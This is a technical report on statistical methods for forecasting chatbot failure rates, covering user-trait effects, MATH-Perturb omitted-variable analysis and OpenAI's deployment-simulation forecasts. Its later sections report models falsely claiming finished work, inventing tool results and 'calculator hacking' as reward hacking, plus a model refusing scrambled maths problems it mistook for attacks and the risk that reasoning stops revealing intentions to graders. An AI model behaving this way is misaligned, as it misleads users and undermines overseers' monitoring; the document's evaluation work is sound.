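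**Request types.** An average effect can hide large differences between request types. Suppose half of the 1,000 questions are about coding and half about medicine. In coding, 5 questions fail only with the trait and 5 only without it. In medicine, 35 fail only with the trait and 10 only without it. The trait has no average effect in coding but raises the failure rate in medicine by 5 percentage points. The difference between the two effects is 3.4 times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

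The effect of a user's traits on failure rates can depend on the question. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) found that when a prompt contained a stated identity, Gemma 3 12B was 8.2 points more likely to refuse a request about politics than one about gender. When Llama 3-8B received a biography, it failed less often on TruthfulQA but much more often on SciQ. A developer who combined the two datasets in certain proportions would find no overall effect.

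A developer who tests 20 traits that have no effect, each at the 5% level, has a 64% chance of finding at least one false effect if the tests are independent. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no effect. Holm's correction deals with the false effects by comparing the smallest p-value with 5% divided by 20, the next smallest with 5% divided by 19, and so on, stopping at the first that fails. The example's p-value of about 0.00075 passes the first threshold of 0.0025. If the developer tested 20 traits in each of five request types, the first threshold would be 0.0005 and the same result would fail.

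Some summary measures also grow with the number of traits compared. *AgentFairBench* (2026) warns against counting the profiles for which a model's decision varies across the benchmark's six demographic labels. If the model randomly departs from its usual decision 5% of the time, its decisions will differ between two labels in 9.5% of cases and among six labels in about 26%, even without discrimination.

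### When the test finds no difference

A result that is not statistically significant may only mean that the test was too small. Suppose a developer tests 200 questions, of which 8 fail only when the user has the trait and 5 only when the user doesn't. McNemar's statistic is 0.7, far below the threshold for significance, but the 95% interval for the trait's effect runs from −2 to +5 points. A chatbot that normally fails on 2% of requests could be failing on 7% of those from users with the trait. *ClinicalBench* (2026) found no significant differences between demographic groups of at most 26 patients, and cautions that its analysis "cannot rule out meaningful effect modification".

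To show that a trait is harmless, the developer needs an equivalence margin, the largest effect that would be too small to matter. The two one-sided tests procedure then checks whether the data rule out both an increase and a decrease larger than the margin. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) describes this as shifting the burden of proof. At the usual 5% level, the procedure is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin.

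Suppose the margin is 1 point and the developer tests 1,000 medical questions, of which 10 fail only with the trait and 8 only without it. The difference is 0.2 points and its 90% interval runs from −0.5 to 0.9, so the trait passes. The 200-question test would not pass, because its 90% interval extends to 4.5 points. The developer has to test each request type separately, because an increase in medical failures and a decrease in coding failures could average to zero. Rarer traits and smaller margins require more questions.

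The margin should depend on how the result will be used. If the developer can accept an error of 0.4 points in a type's predicted failure rate, and expects the trait's share of that type's requests to rise from 10% to at most 50%, then an effect of up to 0.4 / (0.5 − 0.1) = 1 point is tolerable. A looser margin can make the test nearly meaningless for a failure rate. *NOLLI* (2026) uses a margin of 10 points to compare puzzles in English and Korean, and finds that 12 models perform equivalently in the two languages, although paired tests detected differences of up to 4.8 points in four of them. A 10-point margin may suit a puzzle benchmark, but it would treat failure rates of 2% and nearly 12% as equivalent.

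The developer should also set the margin before seeing the results, because almost any difference will pass if the margin can be widened afterwards. In *PRISM* (2026), a reviewer suggested a 7-point margin after the researchers had seen the main results. All five comparisons passed, but the researchers labelled the analysis exploratory because the margin was suggested so late.

### Invented biographies and real users

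Few people describe their background before asking a question. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that this set-up is unusual and that their generated biographies are caricatures, which may exaggerate the effect. The set-up could also understate the effect, since real users with little schooling may leave out details the chatbot needs.

Haq and Saldías tested whether stating an identity has the same effect as revealing it through dialect. They gave Gemma 3 12B about 2,200 text fragments to complete. When the user claimed to be a Black man, the model evaded the request 630 times, for instance by asking for the full prompt. It did so 116 times when the instruction was in African American Vernacular English with no stated identity, 95 times with a plain instruction in standard English, and 16 times with an instruction in Singaporean English. A test of stated identity would give a poor estimate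 of what happens when users simply write in their own dialect. The researchers wrote only one instruction for each dialect, so these results do not establish how the model treats real speakers. The second model in the study, Qwen-3-VL-8B, never refused.

The objection is weaker for chatbots with memory. Pulipaka and colleagues note that current assistants usually insert stored facts about the user into the model's input as text, much as the experimenters inserted their invented biographies. The stored facts may still differ from the invented ones.

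Better evidence would come from real requests. With users' permission, a developer could take logged requests from people with stored memories and rerun each one with only the memories removed. To test the effect of wording, the developer could correct the spelling and grammar of real messages, have bilingual reviewers check that the meaning is unchanged, and compare the answers to the two versions. Zhou and colleagues came fairly close to this because they started from real requests, but a language model wrote the less fluent versions.

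Neither test would capture what users choose to say or how they respond to a poor answer. To measure that, researchers could give people from each group the same task, such as finding out whether two medicines are safe to take together, and let them talk to the chatbot in their own words. If the gap in success matched the gap in the biography test, the biographies would be a reasonable substitute for real users. The gap would also reflect differences in skill between the groups, so the developer would still need the replayed requests to learn how much of it comes from the cue itself.

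### How common the trait is

How much a failure rate changes between test users and the target population depends on the change in a trait's share as well as the size of its effect. In the example, a trait adds 5 percentage points to the failure rate for medical requests and nothing for coding. The developer measured a 6% medical failure rate on test users, and 10% of their medical requests carried the trait. If that share is 50% in the target, the medical failure rate will be 6 + 5 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 8%. With 60% of requests about medicine, the chatbot's overall rate will be 5.2% instead of 4%. If the share in the target is 12%, the overall rate will stay close to 4%.

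As with language, we need to know the trait's share for each request type, not just overall. Benchmarks rarely supply these shares, because their designers choose how often a condition occurs. *RealCompanion* (2026) found that only 3.4% of cases in a proportional sample of real conversations required the chatbot to remember something, whereas tests written to measure memory always require it.

A developer can easily obtain some shares by counting spelling errors, languages and stored facts in an existing service's logs, separately for each request type. Education is harder because most requests do not mention it, and a survey of users gives the share of people, not requests. But in a fixed model the trait can affect the answer only through the input, so the developer mainly needs to know how often requests contain some sign of it. If a third of a country's users left school early, but only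 one medical request in fifty reveals this through its wording or the user's stored memories, the effect could still be small.

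## Altered mathematics problems and the variables that text features miss

A developer who knows that language or schooling matters can count how often each appears in users' requests. Requests also contain variables that nobody has listed. An analyst can try to account for these by weighting requests by their text, but must first convert the text into numbers, and weighting cannot correct for anything lost in that conversion. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, studied this loss using mathematics problems that other researchers had slightly altered. They adjusted GPT-4.1's results on the original problems for differences in the text, but the adjusted figure overstated the model's performance on the altered problems.

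### One set of problems in three versions

*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses 279 of the hardest problems from MATH, a collection of American high-school competition problems. Twelve PhD students wrote two new versions of each problem. The simple version changes details such as the numbers, and the original method still solves it. The hard version also differs by only a few words, but the original method no longer works. Both versions have new answers, so a model that recites the old answer fails.

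In one original problem, three people are chosen at random from ten at a round table, and the probability that they sit in consecutive seats is 1/12. In the hard version, the three give presentations in a set order, and the first and third presenters must both sit next to the second. The second presenter must therefore be in the middle seat, which lowers the probability to 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got the hard version wrong in half of 20 attempts, and in about a third of those it treated the problem as the original.

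| Failure rate | Original | Simple changes | Hard changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 5.7% | 5.0% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 7.5% | 9.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o | 33.0% | 38.0% | 60.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 35.5% | 41.6% | 61.3% |

Much stronger models have since replaced these four, but the pattern still illustrates the problem. An analyst who sorted the problems by subject would find nearly the same mix in all three sets and predict nearly the same failure rate for each, but o1-mini's actual rate on the hard set is almost four times the predicted rate.

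### Adjusting by text features

Lin and colleagues treated MATH as the source population and each altered set as a target. They converted every problem into features, using either programs that count words in various categories or language models that turn a text into a list of numbers. They then adjusted for differences in these features with a doubly robust estimate, which, as in the replicated experiments, is correct on average if either its predictions or its weights are correct:

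estimated target rate = average over target cases of the predicted failure probability + average over source cases of weight × (actual outcome − predicted probability)

The actual outcome is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. Suppose the chatbot fails on 1% of coding requests and 6% of medical ones, but the developer's prediction model wrongly gives 2% and 5%. If the target has 40% coding and 60% medical requests, the predictions average 3.8%. The second term corrects this error. Coding requests make up 80% of the test data, have a weight of 0.5 and fail 1 point less often than predicted, which contributes −0.4 points. Medical requests make up 20%, have a weight of 3 and fail 1 point more often than predicted, which contributes +0.6 points. Together they add 0.2 points to the average prediction, which gives the correct rate of 4%.

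If the predictions had been right, the differences between outcomes and predictions would have averaged zero within each type, so wrong weights would not have biased the estimate.

Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, apply the same method to human ratings of AI output when the raters differ from the people who will use the system. They assume that raters and users with the same recorded characteristics would rate the same content alike. The method cannot relax this assumption, because its predictions and weights use the same recorded characteristics and both miss whatever those leave out.

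The doubly robust estimate overestimated GPT-4.1's performance on both altered sets, and by more for the hard changes. Lin and colleagues give two reasons why the adjustment can miss a variable. The variable may lie outside the text, such as who wrote it and why, or a human reader could see it in the text but the numerical features do not capture it.

In this test, loss of information is the more likely reason. GPT-4.1 receives only the text of a problem, and the correct answer does not depend on who wrote it. Huang and colleagues used an OpenAI model to convert each altered problem into numbers, then searched for the most similar of the 279 originals. A score of 1 would mean that the search always ranked the right original first, and the scores were 0.995 for the simple versions and 0.986 for the hard ones. So even when the old method no longer works, the altered problem nearly always looks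 more like its original than like any other problem. The numbers may still contain some trace of the change, but a weighting model would have to learn to find it.

### Problems the model has seen before

Lin and colleagues chose these problems because they expected GPT-4.1 to have seen MATH in training, but not the altered versions. Prior exposure could be an effect modifier, since a model may fail less often on a problem it has seen than on an equally difficult new one. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) describes a way to detect recalled answers. A model that recalls an answer should keep giving it after a small edit to the problem makes that answer wrong, and may stop giving it after the problem is paraphrased, even though the answer is still correct.

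MATH itself allows a rough check, because it has a part intended for training models and a part intended for testing them. Of the 279 problems, 164 came from the training part. The results that Huang and colleagues report for 18 models give these averages:

| Average rise in failure rate | Problems from the training part | Problems from the test part |
|---|---|---|
| Simple changes | 4.2 points | 0.1 points |
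| Hard changes | 21.0 points | 18.2 points |

The simple changes did noticeable harm only where models had probably seen the original, as one would expect if exposure matters. Much of this harm comes from one model, MetaMath-13B, and excluding it lowers the 4.2 to 3.0. Exposure explains much less of the effect of the hard changes, which did nearly as much harm to problems from the test part as to the others. The simplest explanation is that the hard versions are more difficult, as Huang and colleagues intended. But the test part is also public, so models may have seen some of it, in which case the comparison may understate the effect of exposure.

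A model can also remember a method without remembering an answer. Huang and colleagues read 20 errors on the hard set and attributed 40% of o1-mini's and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to old assumptions or techniques that no longer applied. These percentages are rough because the samples were small.

If GPT-4.1 had seen every original and none of the altered problems, the source would contain no unseen problems. This would violate overlap, and the developer could not estimate the failure rate on unseen problems by adjusting the MATH results. The developer would need new problems of the same difficulty as the originals.

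### A limit on the error

When a variable is missing, Lin and colleagues propose reporting a worst case alongside the estimate. They adapt a formula that Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues (2021), in *Long Story Short*, derived for estimates of cause and effect:

worst-case failure rate = doubly robust estimate + ρ × C_Y × C_D × σ × ν

An omitted variable biases the estimate only if it makes both the predictions and the weights wrong in the same cases. The size of the resulting error is the product of the five terms.

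In the earlier example, dosage lookups fail 2% of the time and triage questions fail 10% of the time. Triage makes up half of the medical requests in testing and three quarters in the target, so a developer who records only that a request is medical predicts a failure rate of 6% when the true rate is 8%.

| Term | What it measures | Can the developer estimate it? | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
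| σ | Typical difference between the actual outcome and the prediction | Yes, from source outcomes | 0.237 |
| ν | Unevenness of the weights (the square root of their average square) | Yes, from the features of both populations | 1 |
| C_Y | How much of the remaining variation in outcomes the omitted variable explains | No | 0.168 |
| C_D | How much more uneven the weights become when they include the omitted variable | No | 0.5 |
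| ρ | How closely the errors in the predictions match the errors in the weights, from 0 to 1 | No | 1 |

Since the developer predicts 6% for every medical request, σ is the square root of 0.06 × 0.94. All weights are 1, so ν is 1 too. The true probabilities lie 4 points either side of 6%, so the omitted variable explains 0.04² / 0.0564 = 2.8% of the variation, and C_Y is the square root of 0.028. The correct weights are 0.5 for lookups and 1.5 for triage. Their average square is 1.25, which is 25% higher than when all weights are 1, so C_D is the square root of 0.25. With only two kinds of request, the errors in the predictions and the weights are perfectly correlated, so ρ is 1.

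The product is 0.02, which equals the 2-point difference between 6% and 8%. In practice the developer would have to assume values for ρ, C_Y and C_D. Lin and colleagues define ρ as a squared correlation, but the original formula uses the unsquared correlation. The unsquared correlation is safer because squaring a number between 0 and 1 makes it smaller, which could put the limit below the true error.

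### Choosing a plausible strength

One way to choose the unknown values is to hide a variable the developer has and calculate how strong it would have been. If the chatbot's developer ignored request type, the estimate for the new country would be 2% instead of 4%. For this hidden variable, C_Y is 0.143 and both C_D and ρ are 1, so their product is 0.143. The developer then puts request type back and supposes that some unknown variable is equally strong. With request type included, σ is 0.139 and ν is 1.41, so the error could be as large as 0.143 × 0.139 × 1.41 = 0.028, or 2.8 points, which makes the worst case 6.8%.

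Lin and colleagues do the same with text, either by removing some features or by comparing simple features with richer ones. However, the developer can remove only features that the software has already captured, so hiding a count of emotional words reveals little about how strongly a change in a problem's logic affects failure. Jin and colleagues faced a similar difficulty when they used shifts in participants' recorded characteristics to judge how large shifts in unrecorded characteristics might be.

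Knowledge of the subject can also supply the values. Chernozhukov and colleagues examine whether access to a 401(k), an American workplace pension plan, increases people's savings. After adjusting for income and other characteristics, they found that eligible workers had about $9,000 more in financial assets. Some of this gap could come from unrecorded differences between employers, such as how much they add to workers' contributions. They reasoned from typical employer contributions that these differences might explain about 4% of the remaining variation in assets and 3% of the remaining variation in eligibility. The estimate could then be off by about $4,200, which is too little to remove the effect.

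A worst-case estimate depends on how strong the hidden modifier is assumed to be. Asiaee, Pal and Huling (2026), in *Omitted-Variable Sensitivity Analysis for Generalizing Randomized Trials*, simulated a hidden modifier whose strength they knew. Before they allowed for chance, their ranges never contained the true effect when the assumed strength was too low, and always did once it was high enough.

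### Working backwards from target results

If the developer has some graded results from the target, it can use the formula to calculate the combined strength of the omitted variables, which is the error in the estimate divided by σ × ν. For the chatbot in the new country, the estimate was 4% and the true rate was 8%, so the strength is 0.04 / (0.139 × 1.41) = 0.204, about 1.4 times that of request type.

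Readers cannot tell from this number that the missing variable is language, because the calculation would also have produced 0.204 if the extra failures had come from stricter graders. They also cannot tell from it whether the test data lacked second-language requests. If it did, no finite C_D exists and the formula does not strictly apply.

Lin and colleagues made this calculation for GPT-4.1 with several sets of features. The omitted variables were much stronger for the hard changes than for the simple ones. All the feature sets gave similar results on the simple changes, but on the hard changes, features from GPT-4.1 itself left the least unexplained. For most of the others, ν² was close to 1, the value that would mean no detectable difference between the original and altered problems.

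Lin and colleagues conclude that GPT-4.1's features captured more of the changed logic. That is plausible, but ν is in the denominator, so uneven weights reduce the calculated strength even when the unevenness is only noise. For Empath, one of the word-counting programs, the estimate of ν² was negative, which is impossible for an average of squares.

The formula is more useful before release, when it can show how strong a hidden variable would have to be to change a decision, much like the earlier limit on hidden shifts. For example, a hidden variable would have to be 1.25 times as strong as request type to raise the chatbot's rate from the estimated 4% to an unacceptable 7.5%. The formula can't show whether such a variable exists, but the developer can investigate by reading failures or testing paired requests.

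Assuming too much strength can also reduce performance. Lin and colleagues trained models to do as well as possible in the worst case. In one task, the models predicted how positive readers would find a sentence. They were trained on sentences that writers meant to be positive and tested on sentences meant to be negative. Performance improved until the assumed strength reached about 0.8 and then declined. When the task was to detect hate speech on a different website from the one used in training, the best value was only about 0.06.

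### Altered problems and newer models

Later models cope better with some kinds of alteration. Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, argue that changing a problem's numbers or making its logic harder gives ambiguous results. A model that fails after the numbers change may have reasoned badly or miscalculated, and one that fails on a harder problem may have reached the limit of its ability. They therefore kept the mathematics of competition problems the same and scrambled only the text, for example by reversing the word order, and told the models how to unscramble it.

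Across 13 kinds of scrambling, accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by 53% for the small open-weight model Nemotron-7B. Accuracy fell by 52% for Claude Opus 4.6, mostly because it refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that safety filters mistook the scrambled text for an attack. A wrong answer on this test is ambiguous, because the model has to decode the text before it can solve the problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 99% of one year's problems when the text ran back and forth along rows, but 65% when it ran up and down columns.

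Ordinary rewording can still lower accuracy substantially if someone searches for the wording that lowers it most. *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (2026) tested 12 models on standard computer-science problems that AI agents had repeatedly rewritten to make them harder to answer. Average accuracy fell from 86.0% to 56.4% on problems with known fast solutions, and from 61.4% to 41.9% on problems without them. The models' advantage on the easier class shrank from 24.6 points to 14.5, which suggests that part of it came from familiar textbook phrasing. Users do not search for the wording that defeats a model, so the size of these drops is weak evidence about failure rates in ordinary use. Recording whether a request uses textbook wording is still useful, because a test set built from textbook problems would contain far more of it than real requests do.

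## OpenAI's forecasts of misbehaviour from replayed conversations

The forecast for the altered mathematics problems failed mainly because the numerical features left out part of what mattered in the text. A company that already runs a popular chatbot can avoid that loss by giving its new model whole conversations from the old one, a method OpenAI calls deployment simulation. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested it on four GPT-5-series models and compared the forecasts with the models' behaviour after release.

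### Replaying old conversations with a new model

The developer draws a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the old model. It cuts off each conversation after the sampled message, and the new model writes the next reply. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour not yet on the developer's list, and the developer adds any it finds. A grader model then checks each reply for every kind of misbehaviour on the list, and the share of replies it flags is the forecast. After release, the same grader with the same instructions checks replies from live use.

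In the notation used for request types, with h for a conversation up to the user's latest message:

forecast = average over the old model's conversations h of P(new model fails given h, in replay)

live rate = average over the new model's conversations h of P(new model fails given h, in live use)

The replayed conversations already have the same mix of language, spelling, difficulty and every other trait as users' requests, so the developer doesn't have to list the effect modifiers or reweight anything. The forecast is right if people bring the new model the same conversations as the old one, and if the new model responds to a given conversation in replay as it would in live use.

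Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They tracked 20 categories of behaviour. Eleven concern disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine are mostly forms of deception, such as falsely claiming to have finished work. In GPT-5.4's live use, the most common category appeared in 322 of every 100,000 replies and the rarest in about 2.

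The researchers forecast GPT-5.4's rates without having seen the outcomes. For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 they applied the method in retrospect.

### Forecasts and outcomes

OpenAI's usual safety tests include a set called Challenging Prompts, of messages from live use that earlier models handled badly. The set covers nine of the disallowed-content categories, which gives 27 cases over three model changes. In 13 of these cases, the live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of the 13 (92%) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). Over all 27 cases, deployment simulation was right in 20 and Challenging Prompts in 16.

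The comparison has only 13 cases. Challenging Prompts missed six of them, but three of those were for extremism, where no model had produced a violation on the difficult prompts, so the test predicted no direction. Without extremism, the simulation scores 9 out of 10 and Challenging Prompts scores 7. Across all 13 cases, the simulation was right and the prompts wrong in five, and the reverse never happened. If the two methods were equally good, a split this uneven would occur about 6% of the time. The true figure is probably higher because categories tend to rise or fall together within a release.

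Forecasting the rate itself is harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. For example, if the true rate was 10 per 100,000, the forecast could be 15 or 6.7. The researchers compared the GPT-5.4 forecasts with a simple baseline that assumes each behaviour will be as common as it was with the previous model.

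| Replies per 100,000 | GPT-5.2, live | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presenting as fact what its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Presenting uncertain information as certain | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
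| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation forecast the tripling of false statements about tools almost exactly, where the simple alternative was badly wrong. But it also forecast that fabricated facts would halve, and they became more common. To combine such results, the researchers had chosen a score in advance, with p for the forecast rate and q for the live rate:

score = −[q × ln(p) + (1 − q) × ln(1 − p)]

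The simulation had the lower, and therefore better, score in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly higher. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least as favourable to the simulation would occur about 66% of the time, so the test gives no support to the claim that simulation beats "same as the last model". Errors in common behaviours dominate the average, so removing a single category can change it substantially. Leaving out fabricated facts would put the simulation ahead, while leaving out false statements about tools would make its deficit two and a half times as large.

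Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better in the categories that mattered, those whose live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. It came closer to the live rate than simply reusing the last model's rate in 8 of these 11 categories, compared with 3 of the nine that changed less. That comparison favours the simulation by construction, because reusing the last model's rate must be wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in every category selected for having changed that much. The developer also doesn't know before release which categories those will be.

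The researchers registered their first set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. After the release they improved the replay software and registered a second set on 20 April, a day before they looked at the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, they found two mistakes, one that had weakened the estimates from Challenging Prompts and a copying error that recorded GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7. The table gives the results Williams and colleagues report for each stage.

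| Stage | Closer than "same as the last model" | p-value | Closer than Challenging Prompts | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts made before release | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| New forecasts, outcomes still unseen | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| After the two corrections | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

Both corrections made the simulation look worse, so there is little reason to suspect the researchers looked only for mistakes whose correction would improve their results. They say the last comparison with Challenging Prompts should not count as confirmatory, even though its p-value is below 5%. The only forecasts made before the model's release did not convincingly beat either alternative.

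### Was it the conversations or the environment?

A forecast can be wrong because users have different conversations with the new model than the ones replayed, or because the replay differs from live use in some other way. The researchers call these other differences the environment, which includes the software that runs the model and the behaviour of tools such as web search. After the release, they could separate the two causes by replaying GPT-5.4 again, this time on its own conversations with users.

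| Comparison | What differs | What the gap measures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 replayed on GPT-5.2's conversations, and on its own | Conversations | Change in the conversation mix |
| GPT-5.4 replayed on its own conversations, and GPT-5.4 in live use | Environment | Unrealistic replay |
| GPT-5.4 replayed on GPT-5.2's conversations, and GPT-5.4 in live use | Both | Error of the forecast |

The errors multiply:

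live rate / forecast = (replay on new conversations / replay on old conversations) × (live rate / replay on new conversations)

Suppose the forecast for some behaviour is 12 per 100,000, the replay on the new conversations gives 6, and the live rate is 10. The change in conversations halved the rate, and the change in environment multiplied it by 1.67. The forecast is too high by only a factor of 1.2 because these two larger errors nearly cancel. A developer who compared only the forecast with the live rate would trust the method too much.

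Unlike the earlier split into a mix part and a conditional part, this one can be done in only one order, because nobody can run GPT-5.4 live on conversations people had with GPT-5.2.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfectly realistic replay, the worst error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5, compared with 21 in the actual forecasts. Williams and colleagues call this somewhat surprising. Over these releases, changes in how people used the models mattered much less than the software around the model, although changing use is the obvious worry about replaying old conversations.

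### Calculator hacking

The error of 21 concerns a behaviour that first appeared in GPT-5.1, in which the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while acting as though it had searched the web. OpenAI's researchers call this calculator hacking. They count it as reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the measure that training rewarded without doing what the developer wanted.

The rate with GPT-5.2 was 11.0 per 100,000 replies. The simulation forecast that it would fall to 1.7 with GPT-5.4, but it rose to 35.2. Chance cannot explain the gap, since 100,000 replies would contain about 35 cases at the live rate and about two at the forecast rate. A forecast of no change from GPT-5.2 would have been wrong by a factor of 3.2.

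In the published figures, changes in conversation caused an error of at most a factor of about 2.5 in any category, so replaying GPT-5.4 on its own conversations could have given at most about 1.7 × 2.5 = 4.3 cases per 100,000. The live rate was 35.2, so by this rough estimate the environment accounts for a factor of at least 35.2 / 4.3, or about 8.

Reweighting could not have closed this gap, because the replay on GPT-5.4's own conversations already has the right mix of conversations. Perfect weights would have raised the forecast from 1.7 to 4.3 at most. Heavily overweighting the few conversations with calculator hacking could produce 35.2, but it would misrepresent what people ask for and distort the forecasts for other behaviours.

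The environment is an effect modifier here, and overlap fails because no replayed conversation took place in the live environment. The only remedy is to make the replay more like live use.

Williams and colleagues suspect that such errors arose mainly because they replayed conversations with different software from the software that served ChatGPT, a practice they have since changed. They also mention tools, whose results depend on things outside the conversation, such as what a web search returns that day. They do not establish which difference suppressed calculator hacking. Calculator hacking requires a browser, so the model would have fewer chances to do it in a replay that offered the browser less often or in which the browser worked differently.

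In the retrospective study of GPT-5.1, the automated audit of replayed conversations would still have discovered calculator hacking before release. An audit needs only a few clear cases, but a forecast of the rate is accurate only if such cases are as common in replay as in live use.

For GPT-5.4, OpenAI predicted that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in more than about 3 of every 100,000 replies. A behaviour at that rate would appear about 20 times in the 700,000 sampled conversations, with about a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than 10 times. The audit of live conversations found nothing new. The inference assumes that the audit never misses a behaviour that appears 10 times or more, and the only evidence for this is that it once caught a fairly common behaviour.

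### Changing one thing at a time

The split works because each comparison changes only one thing. The developer can use the same idea to estimate the new model's live rate from the old model's live rate, which it already knows.

| Run | Model | Conversations | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2's | Live |
| 2 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2's | Replay |
| 3 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.2's | Replay |
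| 4 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's | Replay |
| 5 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's | Live |

Each run differs from its neighbour in one respect, so the four comparisons together explain the whole change. The developer can carry out runs 1 to 3 before release. Comparing runs 1 and 2 shows how unrealistic the replay is for the old model, which gives the developer an early warning. Comparing runs 2 and 3 shows the effect of the new model alone.

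Comparing runs 2 and 3 also removes any distortion that affects both models equally. For harassment, the simulated rates were 37.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, while GPT-5.2's live rate was 56.0. The replay evidently underestimates harassment, and if it does so by the same proportion for both models, a better forecast for GPT-5.4 is 56.0 × 36.5 / 37.6 = 54.4. GPT-5.4's live rate was 63.4.

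The assumption of equal proportions can fail, like Goodall's similar assumption about Autopilot. For help with non-violent crime, the live rate was 11.4, and the same correction changes a close forecast of 12.0 to 8.0. Across the nine categories with published figures, the correction would have reduced the typical error only from a factor of about 1.5 to about 1.4.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety document, compares a simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol with a simulation of GPT-5.5. It forecasts that disallowed sexual content will rise 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and that false claims of completed work will fall by about 30%. The card uses a 10% significance level without correcting for the number of categories, so some of these changes could be due to chance.

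OpenAI also replayed GPT-5.5 on its own conversations and compared the result with live use, as in runs 1 and 2. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content, where the errors were mostly consistent with chance. It was 1.5 for misaligned behaviour, where several errors were too large to be explained by chance. The simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol contained no calculator hacking, which is encouraging, but the replay of GPT-5.4 also contained very little of it. To interpret this result, a reader would need to know whether the improved replay reproduces calculator hacking in a model known to do it.

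OpenAI could not fairly compare its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 with that model's live rates, because it had changed the simulation software too much in between. The method's main attraction is that anyone can check a forecast after release, but only if the developer keeps a working copy of the old measurement.

### Limits of the forecasts

The sample contains only conversations from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excludes temporary chats, business accounts, OpenAI employees, conversations with attached files, and API traffic. The live rates used to check the forecasts exclude the same traffic, so a forecast could match them and still be wrong for a company that builds a product on the model.

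Replaying a conversation regenerates only one reply, so the earlier replies are still the old model's. In live use the new model would have written those too, and people might have responded differently or left sooner. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement. Their split is also somewhat reassuring. GPT-5.4's own conversations contain its own earlier replies, so any effect of those replies is part of the change in conversations, which never exceeded a factor of about 2.5.

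A language model, GPT-5 Thinking, graded the replies for misbehaviour. If it wrongly flagged one good reply in 10,000 in every category, it would add 10 per 100,000 to each rate, which is more than the whole live rate for extremism (4.6) or self-harm (3.7). Using the same grader before and after release makes the forecast and the outcome comparable, but both can be wrong by the same amount. For misaligned behaviour, the grader also reads the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. If a future model's reasoning stops revealing its intentions, the forecast and the post-release measurement will miss the same cases and still agree.

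For the typical category of misbehaviour, the rate varied more from week to week under the same model than it did between one model and the next, though the largest changes came from new models. Some of the weekly variation comes from OpenAI's updates to the hidden instructions that ChatGPT receives, rather than from changes in what people ask. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 used conversations from 11 December to 31 January, which includes the winter holidays, while the outcomes come from 12 to 26 March. The researchers now think they should have used only the most recent conversations. Older ones give a larger sample and cover more of the year, but they are a poorer guide to the weeks just after a release.

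If a release adds a tool that people have never had, the old conversations contain no requests for it, and overlap fails for those requests. Williams and colleagues warn that their results do not show that the method works after such a change. OpenAI also does not expect to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations, for example, would probably not appear in a sample of a million. For rare failures, the researchers suggest over-sampling conversations in which failure is more likely and then correcting for it. The correction uses the reweighting formula, with small weights for the risky conversations.

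OpenAI's private logs are also the best data for this method, though outsiders can replay public conversations with larger errors.

### Coding agents and simulated tools

Replay is hardest for agents, which carry out tasks by running commands, editing files and contacting other services. A single coding task can involve hundreds of these tool calls, and each result depends on the state of files and systems outside the conversation. That state often cannot be rebuilt exactly. Letting an unreleased model act on the real systems could cause the damage that the forecast is meant to anticipate.

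Williams and colleagues had a second language model play the part of the tools. When the agent issues a command, the simulator writes the result that the command would probably have produced. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. The simulator worked much better with four kinds of help:

- the original conversation, so that an identical command can get an identical result, including any error that occurred at the time
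- a copy of the code as it stood at that moment, in which the simulator can actually run many of the commands
- a searchable collection of past commands and their results
- read-only access to network services

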